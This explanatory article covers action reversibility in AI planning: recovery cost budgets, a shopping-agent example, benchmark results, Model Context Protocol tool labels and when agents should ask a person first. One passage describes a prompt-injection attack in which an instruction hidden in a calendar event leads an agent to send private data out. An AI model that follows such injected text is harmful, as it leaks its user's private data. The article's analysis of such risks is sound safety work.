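One example is airing a room, which opens both a door and a window. Closing the door may fail, and closing the window may break it. If both were closed at the start, the action is weakly reversible because the agent may manage to close both again, but it isn't strongly reversible because the window may break and can't be repaired. In a second version, the window can break only in a draught, when the door is open. The agent can therefore shut the door first, trying as often as necessary, and then close the window safely. This makes airing the room strongly reversible from the same starting state, although the action itself hasn't changed.

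Weak reversibility means only that an action might be undone. Med and colleagues point out that rolling a ball weakly undoes resetting bowling pins, since the ball might knock down exactly the pins that were down before.

Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete and deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. These are the same classes as for classical and FOND planning, respectively, even though the question covers many starting states at once.

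### One policy for every starting state

A single recovery policy that works wherever the agent took the action is convenient, but it may not exist even when the action is reversible from each state separately. An agent that tosses a coin showing heads can undo the toss by tossing until heads comes up again, and the same goes for tails. But the action a policy prescribes depends only on the current state. When the coin shows tails, whether the agent should stop or toss again depends on how the coin lay at the start, which the current state doesn't include.

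The precondition of "carry" doesn't mention the soup, so the robot can carry a full bowl or one whose soup has already spilled. After a spill, both cases look the same, so a recovery policy can't determine whether to refill the bowl. Med and colleagues prove more generally that if an action can change a fact that its precondition doesn't specify, no single policy strongly reverses the action from every state.

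A modeller can avoid this problem by splitting "carry" into two actions, one for a full bowl and the other for a spilled bowl. Each precondition then specifies the value of every fact that the action can change, so the recovery policy for the first action has to restore a full bowl.

### What it costs to go back

A recovery that takes a month and one that takes a second both count as reversals. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, a 2026 paper by Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, adds costs to Med and colleagues' definitions. Every action has a positive cost, and a recovery policy has two totals:

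best-case reversal cost = max over *s* and *s*′ of the cheapest execution from *s*′ back to *s*

worst-case reversal cost = max over *s* and *s*′ of the dearest execution from *s*′ back to *s*

Here *s* is any state in which the agent might take the action, and *s*′ is any outcome of taking it there. "Best case" assumes good luck only during the recovery, since both totals use the outcome of the original action that makes them largest. An action is reversible within a budget *k* if some recovery policy keeps the relevant total at or below *k*.

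Suppose the robot can fetch the tray at a cost of 1 and refill the bowl at a cost of 2, and both actions always work. Starting with a full bowl, "carry" then has these recovery costs:

| Outcome of "carry" | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | fetch | 1 |
| Messy delivery | fetch, then refill | 3 |
| No movement | nothing | 0 |
| Spill in the kitchen | refill | 2 |

Both totals are 3. If fetching the tray can fail and leave it in the ward, the best case is still 3, but the total for a recovery with *n* failed attempts is 3 + *n*. Fairness doesn't limit *n*, so the worst case has no maximum.

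A recovery's worst-case cost is infinite if the recovery can loop. Otherwise, the recovery has finitely many executions, and its worst-case cost is the highest cost among them.

### A shopping agent

The paper's running example is an agent that buys things online for a user. It searches for a suitable item, adds it to the cart and places the order. Adding the item may fail because it sells out, and the agent then has to search again. After the agent places an order, the item may or may not have shipped. The agent can cancel an unshipped order or return a shipped item. Returning an item costs 10, and every other action costs 1.

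Adding an item to the cart is easy to undo. If the item is in the cart, the agent removes it, and if it has sold out, the agent searches again. Either way, the agent returns to its previous state, with a candidate item in view, at a cost of exactly 1.

Undoing an order means getting back to a full cart. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it again, which costs 3. If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item instead of cancelling, then searches and adds it again, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The best-case cost is the larger of the two, 12. There is no finite worst-case cost because the item may sell out again each time the agent tries to add it.

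The paper works out these two actions. The costs of two others follow from the same description:

| Action | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an item | 1 | 12 |
| Add it to the cart | 1 | 1 |
| Remove it from the cart | 1 | no finite bound |
| Place the order | 12 | no finite bound |

The first and third rows look wrong. Undoing the removal of an item has no finite bound because putting it back may fail repeatedly. To undo a search and get back to having no candidate item, the agent tries to add the item, which works if the item has sold out. If the item lands in the cart instead, the only route with a bounded cost is to buy it and return it.

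These results come from requiring a return to the exact earlier state. A user who regrets an order usually wants the money back and doesn't care about refilling the cart. Cancelling or returning the order gets the money back for at most 10, with no loop. The modeller therefore has to choose which facts a recovery must restore, which takes some of the judgement that the test seemed to avoid.

The lack of a bound can also make an outcome seem more dangerous than it is. If adding an item fails with probability 0.1 each time, independently, undoing a shipped order costs an average of 10 + 2/0.9, or about 12.2. The paper leaves out average costs because a nondeterministic model has no probabilities. A fault budget would still provide a bound. If the recovery has to survive at most *n* failed attempts to add the item, it costs at most 12 + 2*n*.

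### Computing the budgets

For each outcome of an action, the program described in the paper searches for a plan that starts from the facts that must hold after that outcome and restores the action's precondition. It considers only actions confined to the facts in that precondition, so the plan can't change anything else in the state.

For the best case, the program lets a classical planner choose every outcome on the way back and find the plan with the lowest cost. The budget is the largest such cost over all outcomes of the original action. For the worst case, a FOND planner looks for the policy that minimizes the highest cost of any execution. The program then merges the policies for the outcomes into one, which is safe if no two of them assign actions to the same state.

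A budget found this way is only an upper limit, because a recovery that needs a smaller budget may use actions that are not in the program. Likewise, if a recovery has no finite bound, the model may still contain another recovery that does.

The researchers ran the program on 1,871 actions from 20 standard FOND test problems. In 693 of them, the action can change a fact that its precondition doesn't mention, which rules out a single strong recovery policy from the outset. With every action costing 1, the results were:

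| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Finite worst-case budget | 383 |
| Return guaranteed under fairness, but no finite worst case found | 506 |
| Return possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Undecided | 813 |

Finite worst-case budgets are small, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 2. Best-case budgets have a median of 5, largely because of one air travel problem. It contains 504 of the 900 actions that have a best-case budget, and their budgets average 7.2, compared with about 1.1 for the rest. The same 504 actions make up nearly all of the second row, so the figures are a poor guide to how common unbounded recoveries are in general.

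Computing time was not an obstacle on problems of this size. On a laptop, the check took about 0.05 seconds per action in the best case and about four seconds in the worst. A quick test rejects an action if even an optimistic estimate of the recovery cost exceeds the budget, since no recovery could then stay within it. Of the 1,178 eligible actions, this test rejected 788 for a budget of 1 and 64 for a budget of 10.

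### Asking a person first

Canonaco and colleagues suggest using these budgets to decide when an agent may act alone. If an action's worst-case budget is finite and small enough, the agent goes ahead. If the action is irreversible or only weakly reversible, or has no acceptable bound, the agent asks a person first. The shopping agent would fill the cart by itself and ask before ordering.

Daum and colleagues mention a 1997 spacecraft controller with a rule of this kind, which allowed irreversible actions only to repair failures. Unlike a simple yes-or-no check, a budget keeps an agent from treating a costly return process like a click on "remove".

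The proposal has been tested only on planning benchmarks, not on agents that use software tools. In the benchmarks, only 383 of the 1,871 actions have a finite worst-case budget. If these results carry over, an agent would ask a person about roughly 80% of its actions. A more thorough search for recoveries would lower that share, but a person who has to approve every removal from a shopping cart will probably stop reading the requests.

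The threshold also depends on what the costs measure. When the researchers made an action's cost grow with the number of facts it involves, the average best-case budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2, although no action changed category. A cost of 10 for returning an item may include the buyer's trouble but not the seller's.

### Labels on software tools

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting language-model agents to software tools, provides a simpler safeguard. The server that offers a tool can attach four labels to it. The client, which is the program that calls tools for the agent, can use these labels to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation.

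| Label | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not only add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The defaults for missing labels are cautious, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive. Many servers supply no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

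Server developers supply the labels, and the protocol doesn't check them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Under the current schema of the Model Context Protocol, all four labels are therefore only hints, and clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from a server they don't trust. The latest release dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's change log lists only minor changes since then, none to the labels. For firm guarantees, the protocol's blog recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment.

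None of the labels shows whether the agent can undo what a tool does. "Destructive" comes closest, but moving a file to a recycle bin removes it from its folder and is easy to reverse, while sending an email only adds a message and is usually permanent. For the shopping agent, the label would arguably make removing an item from the cart wrongly seem more concerning than placing an order, because removing an item deletes something and placing an order adds something.

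A recovery budget has a clearer meaning, and a program can compute it rather than rely on someone's claim. But the program needs an action model, which the protocol doesn't supply. A tool's definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, its input and output formats, and the labels. It has no formal preconditions or list of outcomes, so somebody would have to write them. If the server's developers did, the problem of trust would return, because developers who knowingly give a tool a false label can also leave an outcome out of its list.

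Labels on single tools also don't cover dangers that come from combining tools. The blog describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, sees text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can hide an instruction in a calendar event, for example, and the agent follows it and sends the private data out. Whether a tool that searches emails is dangerous therefore depends on the other tools in the session. A reversibility check covers all the actions together, but only to find a way to undo an outcome. It can detect that a shipped order has become permanent because the shop withdrew its return process, but not that two reversible actions together leak a secret.

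### Harm that leaves no trace

An agent shares a folder of patient records with the wrong person and withdraws access a minute later. If the model represents only whether the folder is shared, withdrawing access restores the original state in one action, even though that person may have read the records. To make sharing irreversible in the model, as it should be, the modeller has to think of adding the fact "an outsider has read the records", which no action can make false.

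Adding facts to the model helps less when the harm happens before the original state is restored. Suppose an agent restarts a hospital's server and every setting is back in place an hour later. The restart counts as reversible under any comparison of the states before and after, but no doctor could look up a patient's allergies during that hour. The modeller could add a large penalty for each hour without service, but choosing its size again requires a value judgement about harm.

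The opposite error, treating an outcome as bad because it is irreversible, is at least as common, since agents usually act to bring about lasting changes. The patient eating the soup can't be undone, but it is the purpose of the delivery. A rule that sends every irreversible action to a person would stop the robot just as it succeeds. Irreversibility is therefore better used as a reason to examine an outcome than as a reason to reject it. Someone can then review the short list of outcomes the agent can't undo before specifying the values needed to judge them.

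A recovery budget, like a plan's guarantee, covers only the outcomes listed in the model. If the shop may refuse a return and the model omits this, the budget of 12 is wrong. Omitting an outcome in which nothing happens can also make a budget wrong. If a modeller forgets that fetching the tray may fail, the calculated worst-case cost of undoing "carry" is 3 when it should be unbounded.

The software behind Med and colleagues' 2024 results discarded outcomes that change nothing. Canonaco and colleagues put them back, because a failed attempt is a real outcome and can create a loop in the recovery. Med and colleagues have also published a correction that reclassifies actions in two test problems, one about walking along a beam and one about a forest, from strongly to weakly reversible.
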